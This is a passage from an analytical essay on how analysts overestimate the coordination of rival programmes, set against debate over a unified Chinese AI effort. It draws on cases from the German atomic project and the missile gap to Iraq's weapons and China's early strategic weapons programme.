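People easily overlook alternative explanations. In a 1977 experiment that Heuer describes, Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues gave experienced mechanics a diagram of the reasons a car might not start and asked them to estimate how many of 100 failures each reason would account for. Another group got the diagram with three of its seven main branches missing. Those mechanics should have moved all the missing cases into the category for other problems, but they moved only about half. Someone who reads about a foreign government usually has a much less complete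 list of possible explanations for what it does.

### Who gains from a single rival

People can make these mistakes without a motive, but some do have one. Jervis's eighth hypothesis is that decision-makers tend to see other states as more hostile than they are, partly because parts of every bureaucracy feel it is their job to be suspicious. He cited an experiment in which Hans Toch and Richard Schulte showed ambiguous pictures to police students, and the advanced students saw violence more often than the beginners did. Jervis added that nobody could say which group was more accurate. Training had made the advanced students more likely to see violence, and an intelligence officer's training may have a similar effect.

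Jervis did not conclude that governments should always correct for their suspicions. They have to weigh the likelihood and harm of an unnecessary arms race against those of wrongly trusting an enemy, and a leader might reasonably prefer to risk the arms race. That is a reason for cautious policy, but it doesn't make the rival any more united. An official who says "China is unified" when they mean "we should prepare for a unified China" is presenting a judgment about risk as a fact about China.

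Officials and companies also have a financial reason to emphasise the threat. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, Transformer reports in its 2026 investigation of industry lobbying. Over those years the defence contractor Palantir and the data company Scale AI urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China, and both won large contracts, with Scale's worth $249 million in 2022. The day after Trump's 2025 inauguration, Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, bought a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* telling him that America had to win "the AI War". Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund soon after publishing his essays. It now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres.

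Other companies have used China to argue against regulation. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before release. The website warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". A group funded by Meta ran advertisements in 2025 about the race with China, and its chief executive has argued that a patchwork of state laws would help China surge ahead. Later that year Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched a political fund that raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies they think would let China take the lead. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, told the publication Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

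In its comments on the Trump administration's AI plan, OpenAI mentions China more than 30 times and brings it into every proposal, including one to loosen copyright limits on training data. It contrasts American-led AI with "CCP-built" AI, meaning AI built by the Chinese Communist Party. This phrase implies that China's AI effort is unified as well as ambitious. It describes Chinese AI as the party's own product, which does not fit Qian's registry data.

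The companies make serious arguments. Wang told a House subcommittee that the country that brings new technology into warfare fastest wins. OpenAI says that AI built on democratic principles should prevail over authoritarian AI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic warns that China could overtake the United States economically and militarily if it gets powerful AI first, and he wants tighter controls on chip exports. Nvidia, which sells the chips, calls such controls "misguided" and thinks America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Both companies have a commercial reason for their view, since tighter controls would hold back Anthropic's foreign competitors and looser ones would give Nvidia more customers. Nvidia's case also shows that a company can profit from playing down the danger of selling to a rival.

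Transformer also has interests, which it discloses. The article's author helped write the Ó hÉigeartaigh paper that the article relies on. The magazine's main funder is the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, which once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic. The foundation also funded CSET and RAND, which the article lists among the groups that seem to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking about China. The article therefore partly criticizes the magazine's own funder, which makes the criticism somewhat more credible. The author accepts that some advocates of the race narrative sincerely believe it and have legitimate concerns.

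A speaker with something to gain can be right, sincere or not, and so can a stubborn one. Jervis observed that Winston Churchill fitted Nazi actions into what he already believed, much as Neville Chamberlain did, and Churchill happened to have the better theory. Wang would probably have bought his advertisement whether or not China had a unified AI effort, since Scale AI stood to gain either way. In the terms of the worked example, both likelihoods are about the same, so the advertisement should leave the analyst's estimate roughly where it was. Lowering the estimate because Wang had something to sell would be as much of a mistake as raising it because of the advertisement.

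## Rival programmes that were misread as centrally directed

Archives, inspections and the accounts of former officials sometimes let historians compare what one government believed about another with what was happening there. Historians now know a good deal about five programmes that alarmed Western governments between 1939 and 2003. Outsiders misjudged all five, so these cases can't show how often such mistakes happen, and outsiders have noticed some other governments' directed programmes too late. Some of the five rivals were less united than outsiders thought, while others were united enough but outsiders misjudged how much they were building or what they wanted.

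### The German atomic project

In December 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered that uranium atoms could split. Physicists who had fled Europe soon feared a German bomb. The letter that Albert Einstein signed to President Roosevelt in August 1939 mentioned two small signs of one. Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized, and the son of a senior German official worked at a Berlin institute where scientists were repeating American experiments on uranium. Both signs were real, and they seemed to show that the German government had a clear goal.

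Several German offices were interested in nuclear research. Abraham Esau of the Reich Research Council, a state body that funded science, called a meeting of physicists in April 1939, while two scientists in Hamburg wrote separately to the army about nuclear explosives. The army took charge that September and pushed Esau aside. The Post Office also paid for nuclear research at the private laboratory of the inventor Manfred von Ardenne. Fritz Houtermans, a physicist there, reported in 1941 that a reactor could produce a new explosive element, now called plutonium, but his report had little effect on the main project.

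Early in 1942 the German army decided that nuclear weapons would not affect the war and handed most of the work back to the research council. That June the physicist Werner Heisenberg briefed Albert Speer, the armaments minister. Speer recalled that the scientists asked for so little money that he suggested they take more. Kurt Diebner, who had managed the project for the army, kept his own group, which competed with Heisenberg's for uranium and heavy water, a liquid that helps a reactor run. In the last weeks of the war Heisenberg's group hung 664 uranium cubes in a tank in a cave at Haigerloch, but the reactor never sustained a chain reaction. Diebner's group had about 400 more cubes. Timothy Koeth and Miriam Hiebert argued in *Physics Today* in 2019 that the Germans would have come much closer to a working reactor if the two groups had pooled their cubes.

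The rivalry therefore hindered the Germans somewhat, but it probably wasn't the main reason they had no bomb. The historian Mark Walker puts more weight on the army's judgment in 1942 that Germany could not make the weapon in time. The United States spent about $2 billion on its bomb and employed more than 100,000 people, so even a fully unified German project with a few million marks would still have failed.

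The Allies' main error was thus to overestimate the size of the German nuclear effort. In May 1942 James Conant, who helped to run the American one, warned that a delay of even three months might be fatal. That warning did not depend on Germany being well organised, since one successful German laboratory would have been enough to justify it. The Allies' fear was reasonable at first, because Germany had some of the world's best physicists, a strong chemical industry, uranium, and control of a heavy-water plant in Norway.

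The fear of a German atomic bomb became harder to defend later in the war. By early 1944 British intelligence doubted that Germany was doing any large-scale work, though General Leslie Groves, who commanded the American project, was unwilling to rely on that assessment. In November 1944 an American intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that the Germans were nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, when he learned that Germany had given up. Nearly everyone else stayed, and the project, which had begun out of fear of Germany, went on to produce the bombs dropped on Japan.

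### The missile gap

The missile gap was the belief, from 1957 to 1961, that the Soviet Union would soon have far more intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) than the United States. In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful ICBM test, and that autumn it launched the first two artificial satellites. In December American intelligence agencies estimated that it could have 500 ICBMs ready for use sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961. In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that his country was mass-producing them. Parkinson and Potter's *Closing the Missile Gap* reports that CIA analysts accepted his claim as fact in a paper that June.

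The Americans knew a lot about Soviet missile tests because they could detect nearly every successful launch. In August 1959 a panel of outside experts found that the Soviet Union had carried out only 15 tests since the previous November, when the panel had expected 20 to 30. The experts concluded that the programme was moving at a deliberate pace, not as a crash effort. But the Americans knew almost nothing about missiles ready for use. In February 1960 a CIA manager, Roland Inlow, reported that nobody had yet identified a single launch site outside the testing programme. He estimated that the equivalent of only 10 to 12 full-time analysts were working on the problem.

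The estimators asked what a sensible rival would do. Howard Stoertz explained their reasoning in a 1968 review, filed as the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970). The estimators expected a large, steady build-up because the Soviet Union seemed able to produce one and ICBMs would be so valuable to its strategy. They counted the American bases that Soviet missiles could threaten and concluded that the best time for the Soviet Union to gain an advantage would be mid-1961, before the United States had moved its own missiles into protected sites. They also decided that launch sites might exist even though none had been found. Each step was reasonable, but the result depended heavily on what the estimators thought the Soviet Union must want.

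Parkinson and Potter compare the February 1960 estimate and the Air Force's dissent from it with the number of launchers that analysts later established.

| Date | Actual launchers | Agreed estimate | Air Force estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1960 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

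The agreed US estimate of Soviet ICBM numbers for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high. The first Soviet ICBM weighed about 500,000 pounds, needed rail transport and used fuel that could not be stored inside it. *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961), later published by the State Department, concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of these missiles and press on with a smaller one. Khrushchev admitted years later that the early missile had been "only a symbolic counterthreat", according to the history site Weapons and Warfare.

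Sergei Korolev, who had designed the first Soviet missile, offered the R-9 as its successor, but the military preferred a rival design, the R-16. That contest affected which missile the Soviet Union built, but it doesn't seem to explain why there were so few in 1961. Outsiders were right that one leadership was making the main decision, but they guessed the decision wrong. The missile gap is therefore a poor example of overestimating coordination. Outsiders overestimated the number of missiles because they had a mistaken idea of what a rational Soviet government would do.

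The agencies also disagreed about Soviet intentions. The Air Force's intelligence chief, Major General James Walsh, thought the Soviet Union wanted decisive superiority over the United States, while the other agencies thought it wanted enough missiles to deter an attack and perhaps strike first. In January 1960 the Secretary of Defense, Thomas Gates, told Congress that the missile gap had disappeared because analysts were now judging what the Soviet Union intended to do instead of what it could do. Senators suspected the administration of changing how it measured the gap. They had a point, but the new method still greatly overestimated Soviet missile strength.

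Photographs from aircraft and satellites settled the matter in 1961. The September estimate cut the figure to between 10 and 25 launchers, but the Air Force still thought there had been about 50 in mid-1961, partly because it reasoned that such an aggressive Soviet foreign policy must have a substantial force behind it. But a government with very few missiles might also make threats, to hide how few it has.

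John F. Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap in 1960, and his administration sped up the Polaris and Minuteman programmes in its first months. It went on building after the gap had vanished, and eventually settled on 1,000 Minutemen. The Air Force and many in Congress had wanted more missiles anyway, so belief in the gap was not the only cause.

The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* calls the estimates "reasonable, although erroneous". Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that drafted them, made the best case for that in a note he dictated in February 1961. He wrote that the evidence on production and deployment was so thin that he would have preferred to give no numbers, but the missile was too great a threat for the agencies to stay silent. Soviet secrecy made estimating harder. An annex to the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) describes a system of false addresses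 that hid where missile troops were stationed. The annex also calculates that a single large factory could have made 200 to 300 missiles by mid-1961.

Kent's defence is convincing for 1959, when the best evidence available, the continued testing of the first missile, suggested that the Soviet Union meant to deploy it. It is less convincing for the next year and a half. In April 1960 a working group of analysts found only one operational ICBM site, the test range itself, yet the official estimate for mid-1961 barely changed before the presidential election. The agencies did better on shorter-range missiles. New evidence in 1961 strongly supported their view that the Soviet Union had a large force of about 250 to 300 launchers, most of which threatened Europe.

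### The Soviet computer network

While analysts were correcting the missile estimates, some of their colleagues at the CIA became alarmed about Soviet computers. Cybernetics, which the American mathematician Norbert Wiener introduced in 1948, is the study of control and communication in machines, living things and societies. Soviet newspapers denounced it as a capitalist pseudoscience under Stalin, but scientists rehabilitated it after his death, and by 1961 the Communist Party's programme listed it among the sciences that would help build communism. Its most ambitious supporters wanted to link computers across the country so that planners could run the whole economy through them.

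Slava Gerovitch's *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (Baltic Worlds, 2009) describes the American reaction to Soviet cybernetics. In October 1962 John Ford, who led the CIA's work on the subject, was at the home of the Secretary of Defense, warning Robert Kennedy and other senior officials about a Soviet cybernetic strategy, when news arrived of the missiles in Cuba. Even during the crisis they asked him for more. Ford then wrote that the communist countries had a programme covering the whole bloc, while the United States had neither a programme nor a philosophy. Arthur Schlesinger, an adviser to the president, passed the warning on and added that "we are finished" if Americans went on neglecting cybernetics.

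CIA analysts continued to describe a coordinated effort for several years. The CIA (1964) judged Soviet research into artificial intelligence about as advanced as American research and likely to progress at least as fast. The analysts thought that machines able to make economic and strategic decisions would particularly benefit a "relatively monolithic system" like the Soviet one. *Major Developments in the Sovbloc Cybernetics Programs in 1965* (CIA, 1966) reported that a central council was supervising the field's planned development. The analysts counted more than 100 new computer centres and thought that some might join several thousand others in a "Unified Information Network".

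In the 1960s the Soviet Union had hardly any computers to connect in a network. The Central Economic Mathematical Institute, founded in Moscow in 1963 to design the economic system, had a few crowded rooms and no computer. It got its first one in 1967 and put it in a local high school. Its first network consisted of two computers. Lithuania had nine computers in 1968, and organisations that had one generally refused to share it. The institute's economists asked the Ministry of Defence to let civilians use the network it was building, but the ministry refused. It was getting all the money it asked for, the economists were getting none, and it expected that neither would get any if they cooperated.

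The best-known plan was the All-State Automated System, or OGAS, which the Kiev computer scientist Viktor Glushkov promoted from the early 1960s until his death in 1982. He wanted to connect Moscow to tens of thousands of computer centres in factories and offices. Anatoly Kitov, a military engineer, had already proposed a national civilian network in 1959, possibly before anyone else in the world (Peters 2012, *Normalizing Soviet Cybernetics*). On 1 October 1970 the leadership refused Glushkov the money he had asked for. The P2P Foundation's *OGAS* attributes this mainly to a quarrel between agencies. The Central Statistical Administration was to be in charge, and the finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, saw the plan as a threat to his ministry. The party congress of 1971 approved only local systems.

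The ministries then built those local systems for themselves. *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* (Gerovitch, 2015) compares the ministries to fiefdoms that did not want to share information or power. Each therefore bought equipment that could not communicate with the others'. The number of documents circulating in the economy rose from about 4 billion a year in the early 1970s to about 800 billion by the mid-1980s. A factory manager needed more than 60 signatures to start making an ordinary flat iron.

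Benjamin Peters, a historian of media, goes further in *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016). He argues that the American network ARPANET, which went online in 1969 and led to the internet, succeeded because of state subsidies and collaboration between researchers, and that the Soviet projects failed because self-interested institutions competed without regulation. In *The Soviet Internet*, Peters rejects the simpler explanation that Soviet technology was too backward, because the Soviet military had networks that worked. Gerovitch's figures on the shortage of computers suggest that backwardness still played some part. But the military networks show that the Soviet state could build a network when its leaders gave the job to one organisation and paid for it.

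American analysts mainly erred by overestimating how unified the Soviet effort was. They were right that prominent Soviet scientists wanted the network and that the party had praised cybernetics, but they mistook the scientists' enthusiasm for government policy. Officials were sceptical and worked to delay the reform. The analysts also relied heavily on Soviet publications, where enthusiasts wrote more than the officials obstructing them. In the 1966 report, for example, they inferred from a new index of research papers that the Soviet leadership had become better at managing the whole field.

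In the CIA's defence, the agency took no official position on the threat that Ford described in 1962, and the 1966 report says that the Soviet network was still at an early stage. Soviet officials really had opened new institutes, roughly doubling the number devoted to cybernetics in one year, and after Sputnik few people in Washington wanted to be surprised again.

But other experts were sceptical at the time. President Kennedy asked his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, to look into Soviet cybernetics, and Wiesner gathered a panel in 1963. One member, the economist Kenneth Arrow, thought that Soviet mathematical planning was no more than what American corporations already did. Herbert Simon, who was also involved, recalled that they dismissed the CIA's document as "a fairy story". He added that an alarming verdict would have brought his own field, artificial intelligence, all the money it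 could use. When Wiesner visited the Soviet Union in 1964, the only modern automated factory he could find was a champagne bottling plant.

The scare's effects are hard to determine. From 1963 the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, spent generously on computing, including artificial intelligence at MIT, and Gerovitch thinks the scare drew American science officials' attention to how people and computers work together. But J. C. R. Licklider, who ran the ARPA office, had held ideas about this for years, many of them learned from Wiener's circle. The scare also made the word "cybernetics" politically suspect in the United States. At most, it may have helped a programme that Licklider would have wanted anyway.

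### Japan's Fifth Generation

In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) presented foreign experts at a Tokyo conference with a ten-year plan to build a "fifth generation" of computers that could reason, understand speech and translate between languages. In April 1982 the ministry set up an institute called ICOT to carry out the plan. Kazuhiro Fuchi, its director, staffed it with young researchers on loan from the large Japanese computer companies.

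Many Americans saw this as the next move of a single organisation they called "Japan, Inc." In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned that Japan could dominate the computer industry, and urged the United States to respond with a national effort. They had some reason to worry. MITI had organised a joint project on chip manufacturing in the late 1970s, and Japanese companies had then taken most of the world market for a new type of memory chip. If MITI had brought about that success, it might do the same in artificial intelligence.

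The companies were much less committed than they looked. MITI had hoped they would share the costs, but the government paid for nearly everything, about 54 billion yen or $400 million over the decade. The companies sent some good people but kept selling mainframes, many of them compatible with IBM's, that had little to do with ICOT's designs. By the time the project finished in 1992, it had built working parallel machines for logical reasoning, but ordinary microprocessors had improved so quickly that specialised hardware had lost much of its advantage. Hardly anybody wanted to buy the machines, and the ministry gave the software away.

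Outsiders therefore overestimated how far industry shared the ministry's plan. They also overestimated the project's chances, but for a different reason. ICOT itself was fairly well directed. Fuchi had a clear goal and technical approach, based on programs that work by logical deduction, and he largely kept to them. That was part of the problem, because the approach turned out to be a commercial dead end and a central plan made it harder to abandon. American firms that had invested in similar specialised machines also failed in the late 1980s, but other American companies had tried different approaches.

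In response, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA, formerly ARPA) started its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983. It planned to spend $600 million on machine intelligence in the first five years and to demonstrate the results in a self-driving land vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system for managing naval battles. American computer companies also set up a joint research company, MCC, in Austin, and Britain began its own £350 million programme.

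The Japanese project helped prompt the American initiative but was not its only cause. Robert Kahn, who led the DARPA office concerned, already wanted a large programme to connect research on chips, computer design and artificial intelligence. According to Alex Roland and Philip Shiman's history of the initiative, *Strategic Computing* (2002), Japan was useful in persuading Congress, as was the promise of military applications. The initiative had some of the same weaknesses as the Japanese project, which the United States had overestimated. It fell well short of its most ambitious goals for machine intelligence, though it paid for much useful work on parallel computers.

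The original fear is easier to defend as a judgment about Japanese industry than about ICOT. Japanese firms were formidable in 1982, and anyone who expected them to do well in chips and consumer electronics was right for several years. The mistake was to credit the ministry's plan for their success, and so to treat its next plan as a forecast.

### Iraq's weapons

In December 2002 Iraq gave United Nations inspectors a declaration of about 12,000 pages, stating that it had no chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. This main claim was true, but few Western governments believed it. According to an article republished by Brookings, David Kay, who later advised the American-led group that searched the country, said that everyone who went in had expected the weapons to be easier to find.

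Saddam Hussein's government secretly destroyed its weapons in the summer of 1991, soon after losing the Gulf War, and kept poor records of the destruction. *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020), by Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist who has worked with Iraqi records, explains the problem this created for Iraq. The country was under sanctions that were supposed to end once it had disarmed. Admitting more about its past programmes would prove that it had lied and probably keep the sanctions in place, but if it went on denying everything, inspectors would not be satisfied and the sanctions would stay anyway.

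She adds that Iraq's leaders had "pervasive principal-agent problems". A principal-agent problem arises when someone gives orders to people who have their own interests and are hard to monitor. In August 1995 Saddam ordered officials to cooperate fully with the inspectors, yet many still behaved as if they had something to hide, according to *Cheater's Dilemma*, a Belfer Center notice of one of her talks. Officials also argued with one another about what to disclose and what to deny, according to a University of Oxford description of another talk.

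The order understandably had little effect. Officials had spent four years concealing things for a ruler who punished disloyalty severely, and they could not be sure that he meant the order or would stand by it. Some also had private reasons to keep quiet. Iraqi scientists told American investigators after the war that they had poured away anthrax near one of Saddam's palaces in 1991 and had never dared to admit where. Iraq therefore could not account for the anthrax, and foreign governments took the missing quantities as evidence of a hidden stockpile.

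In January 2003 inspectors found some 3,000 pages of documents in an Iraqi scientist's home, mostly on using lasers to enrich uranium. Iraq said the man had taken his own papers home. Hans Blix, the chief weapons inspector, told the Security Council that the case might not be isolated and that someone might be placing documents in private homes to make them harder to find. His suspicion was reasonable given Iraq's record, but it explained a scientist's behaviour by government policy when the scientist's own habits or fears would have explained it as well.

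Sometimes analysts correctly inferred that an order had come from the top but misread its purpose. In February 2003 the US Secretary of State, Colin Powell, played the Security Council a recording of Iraqi officers discussing the removal of the words "nerve agents" from their radio instructions. American analysts thought the officers were hiding evidence. The words were also consistent with an effort to comply with the UN's demands, and Kevin Woods and two colleagues, who studied captured Iraqi documents for the US military, concluded in *Foreign Affairs* in 2006 that the message was part of such an effort.

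A 2006 CIA review, which the research group National Security Archive (2012) later got released, reached a similar view of the agency's own work. The reviewers faulted analysts for not looking at Iraq's behaviour "through an Iraqi prism". According to *Time*, they also found that Iraq had decided at one point to disclose more and cooperate better, but that its earlier habit of cheating and then retreating made the change hard to believe. Analysts give a great deal of weight to a government's record of effective deception. They then see both cooperation and obstruction as further deception, so almost nothing Iraq did could have lowered their estimate.

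American officials overestimated Iraq's arsenal partly because they saw a single hidden policy behind the conduct of frightened or quarrelling Iraqi officials. But The Foreign Service Journal (2010) reports that Iraq's leaders had deliberately deceived inspectors in the early 1990s, and that Saddam expected to rebuild his arsenal once relations with the rest of the world returned to normal. Outsiders who thought he still wanted such weapons were closer to the truth than those who thought he had them.

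The errors also varied by type of weapon and by date. The Carnegie Endowment concluded in 2004 that before 2002 American intelligence was generally accurate about Iraq's nuclear and missile programmes but overestimated its chemical and biological weapons. This was probably partly because analysts assumed that production would continue to grow despite the inspections and failed to track how old stocks had decayed. Some scholars judge the CIA more harshly, saying that throughout the 1990s it refused to see that inspectors had dismantled the nuclear programme.

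The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. Scholars still dispute how far the mistaken belief caused the war. Stieb (2023), in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?*, divides them into two schools. One holds that the Bush administration went to war mainly because it feared that Iraq would pass weapons to terrorists. The other holds that the administration wanted to preserve American dominance, in which case a more accurate estimate might have changed the public argument more than the decision to invade.

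Jervis, who reviewed the official inquiries in 2006, criticised the analysts for being far too certain, but he did not think better work would have led them to conclude that Iraq had disarmed. Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, had lied about its programmes for years, and was still obstructing inspectors when it had every reason to prove itself innocent. A careful analyst would probably still have suspected that Iraq had some weapons, but the evidence did not justify the confidence with which officials presented that suspicion.

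The Vindicator's *The CIA misread Saddam* reports that Saddam also misjudged Washington's intentions, partly because he thought the CIA was much better at spying than it was. Until the end, he expected to be able to make a deal. A former CIA officer whom an Iraqi official contacted shortly before the invasion said that Saddam saw the whole thing as power politics and could not believe that the United States would destroy his government.

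## Rival programmes that were directed, hidden or underestimated

The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, well before the CIA expected it and less than five years after American investigators learned how little Germany had done towards building one. An analyst who had concluded from the German case that rivals are weaker and less organised than they look would have been wrong about the Soviet Union, and again about China in 1964.

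### The Soviet atomic bomb

In October 1946 the office that wrote America's national intelligence estimates, soon to be part of the new CIA, judged that the Soviet Union could probably make an atomic bomb between 1950 and 1953. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, shows that further analysis made the estimate more precise but less accurate. In July 1948 the CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948) gave the president mid-1950 as the earliest remotely possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable. The office repeated those dates on 24 August 1949, and the first Soviet bomb exploded five days later. According to the National Security Archive, the office's analysts were still writing "mid-1953" three days before President Truman announced the test.

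Some earlier predictions were further off. General Groves predicted that the Soviet Union would need 20 years, and Truman thought it would never match the American achievement, according to War on the Rocks.

The analysts' main mistake concerned uranium. The United States and Britain controlled nearly all the known high-grade ore, and prewar geological surveys suggested that the Soviet Union had little of its own. In January 1947 a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The whole United States made three to five tons a year. Calcium that pure had no use outside nuclear work, and the quantity implied that the Soviet Union might be producing as much as 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The analysts noticed this but trusted the surveys and reasoned that Soviet ore reserves could not support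 so large a programme. But Soviet miners had been working usable deposits in the Urals since 1946.

The CIA raised its estimate of Soviet uranium in 1948. As a result, it increased the number of bombs it expected the Soviet Union to have by 1955, but it did not change its estimated date for the first one.

Many of the analysts had worked on the American bomb, and they used its history as a timetable for the Soviet one. Steury points out that the Soviet Union had advantages the Americans had lacked, including German scientists, reports from its spies, the knowledge that a bomb could work, and a government willing to extract uranium from ore that was sometimes only 1 or 2 per cent uranium.

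American analysts misjudged what the Soviet project could do, but they were right about how unified it was and who controlled it. Stalin had put Lavrenty Beria, the former head of the secret police, in charge in August 1945, and the analysts knew that the interior ministry ran the project's sites.

### A weapons programme in civilian dress

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing or stockpiling such weapons, but its government soon began to enlarge its programme. In 1973 and 1974 it set up Biopreparat, an organisation that outwardly made vaccines and medicines but also developed weapons for the Ministry of Defence. The programme, which Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas describe in their 2012 history, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

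In April 1979 at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk died of anthrax. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The American government suspected a leak from a weapons laboratory, but some Western scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found the Soviet explanation plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson and his colleagues went to the city and worked out where the victims had been in the days before the outbreak. The team reported in *Science* in 1994 that nearly all of them had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory.

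Western governments had suspected for years that the Soviet Union was cheating, but they badly underestimated the size of the programme until Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989.

Ken Alibek was a deputy head of Biopreparat, a secret programme directed by the Soviet state, and moved to the United States in 1992. He said that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were running a secret programme too, although President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969.

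### Wohlstetter's 51 predictions

After the missile gap turned out to be an illusion, many American critics of the arms race came to think that their government habitually exaggerated Soviet forces. The nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter tested this belief in *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974). He collected every long-term prediction of how many missiles and bombers the Soviet Union would deploy from the Secretary of Defense's annual statements from 1962 to 1972, and found 51 that he could check. Each gave a range. The middle of the range was too high only twice, and even the top reached the true number in only nine cases.

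The shortfalls were large. Later estimates included launchers that already existed or that American satellites could see under construction. When Wohlstetter counted only the intercontinental missiles that the Soviet Union went on to add, the number averaged about three times the midpoint of the predicted range.

He blamed the underestimates on embarrassment over the missile gap, which encouraged officials to err the other way, and on a habit of attributing American ideas to Soviet leaders. Many American strategists thought that a couple of hundred missiles were enough to deter an attack. When the Soviet force reached roughly that size in 1964 and 1965, many of them assumed that Soviet leaders would be content. In April 1965 Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, said there was no sign that the Soviet Union was seeking a force as large as America's. Between October 1966 and October 1967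 the Soviet force grew from 340 launchers to 720.

Wohlstetter's critics replied alongside the second part of his article, *Is There A Strategic Arms Race? (II)*. Morton Halperin and Jeremy Stone said that few serious analysts believed America always overestimated the Soviet Union. They thought the errors followed a pattern in which Americans were slow to believe that the Soviet Union could make a breakthrough, then too quick to assume it could mass-produce the weapon, and finally surprised by how long production went on. They also accused Wohlstetter of counting only what suited him, arguing that the government had overestimated how soon Soviet missiles would become accurate and carry several warheads each, which mattered as much as the number of missiles.

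Paul Nitze, who had held senior posts at the Pentagon, noted that in the early 1960s American agencies expected the Soviet Union to build some 2,000 long-range missile interceptors and 6,000 to 8,000 short-range ones. By 1974 it had fewer than 100 long-range interceptors and no short-range ones. Nitze suggested that the forecast was partly why this happened. The United States had put multiple warheads on its missiles to overwhelm the expected defences, and Soviet planners gave up on defences that would no longer work. The CIA's *Watching the Bear* adds that intelligence officers often hedged towards a plausible worst case and rarely considered that Soviet plans might be a response to American ones.

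Another critic, the former defence official Paul C. Warnke, argued about how to respond to an estimate and did not challenge Wohlstetter's figures. According to *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy* (Warnke, 2019), an account by his grandson, he thought that both countries were "apes on a treadmill" and that a lead in nuclear weapons was useless. Wohlstetter's figures also hold up against Halperin and Stone's criticism if they are applied only to launchers and bombers in one decade. By the late 1970s American debate had swung again, and many people feared that Soviet missiles could soon destroy about 90 per cent of America's land-based ones. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) disputes that fear.

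Divisions within the Soviet system could make its arsenal larger than expected. At the end of the 1960s, two Soviet designers, Mikhail Yangel and Vladimir Chelomei, offered competing missiles to replace the older ones. Each had powerful supporters, the dispute became bitter, and the leadership ended up building both. An analyst who lowered the estimate because Soviet weapons designers were fighting one another would have moved it in the wrong direction.

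### Two bombs, one satellite

Chinese leaders call their early strategic weapons effort *liangdan yixing*, "two bombs, one satellite". The word for "bomb" also covers missiles, so the phrase refers to nuclear weapons, the rockets to carry them, and the satellite that China launched in 1970. The effort was directed, and it is the example that people who believe in a directed Chinese AI effort most often have in mind.

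Mao Zedong approved the nuclear programme in January 1955. The missile programme followed in 1956 under Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who managed it for the army, and Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist whom the United States had deported the year before. *China's space development history* (Erickson, 2014) reports that in May 1956 Nie and the heads of 33 agencies agreed to give the new missile academy 30 top specialists and more than 100 graduates, although every ministry was short of engineers. The Soviet Union supplied rockets to copy and about 100 experts until the two governments fell out. The last advisers left in August 1960, during China's famine.

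The party leadership reacted by narrowing its aims. In July 1961 the Chinese Communist Party Central Committee (1961) ordered other ministries to hand over people and facilities to the one building the bomb. That ministry was to receive 86 senior scientific and technical staff, 14 factory and mine directors and party secretaries, a skilled shaft-digging team from the coal ministry, a technical school, the use of a Beijing hospital, and a trade union sanatorium. Its freight would travel as military cargo, and it would have a separate account for medicines.

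Some leaders doubted that a starving country could afford advanced weapons. Mao sided with the weapons builders, and the foreign minister, Chen Yi, said China should make such weapons "even with the last penny". Military regions sent special food rations for the missile academy's scientists. Nie also ruled that the academy must spend five-sixths of its working time on research, which protected it from the political meetings and manual labour required at other institutes.

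In late 1962 the party created the Central Special Commission, the body that later admirers remember best. It had 15 members, including vice-premiers and the ministers whose help the programme needed, and Premier Zhou Enlai chaired it. For this one purpose it avoided the bargaining between ministries that Lieberthal and Oksenberg described, because the ministers met under someone who outranked them all. In December 1963 it gave a nuclear warhead for a missile priority over a bomb for an aircraft, and in 1965 it took over the missile programme as well.

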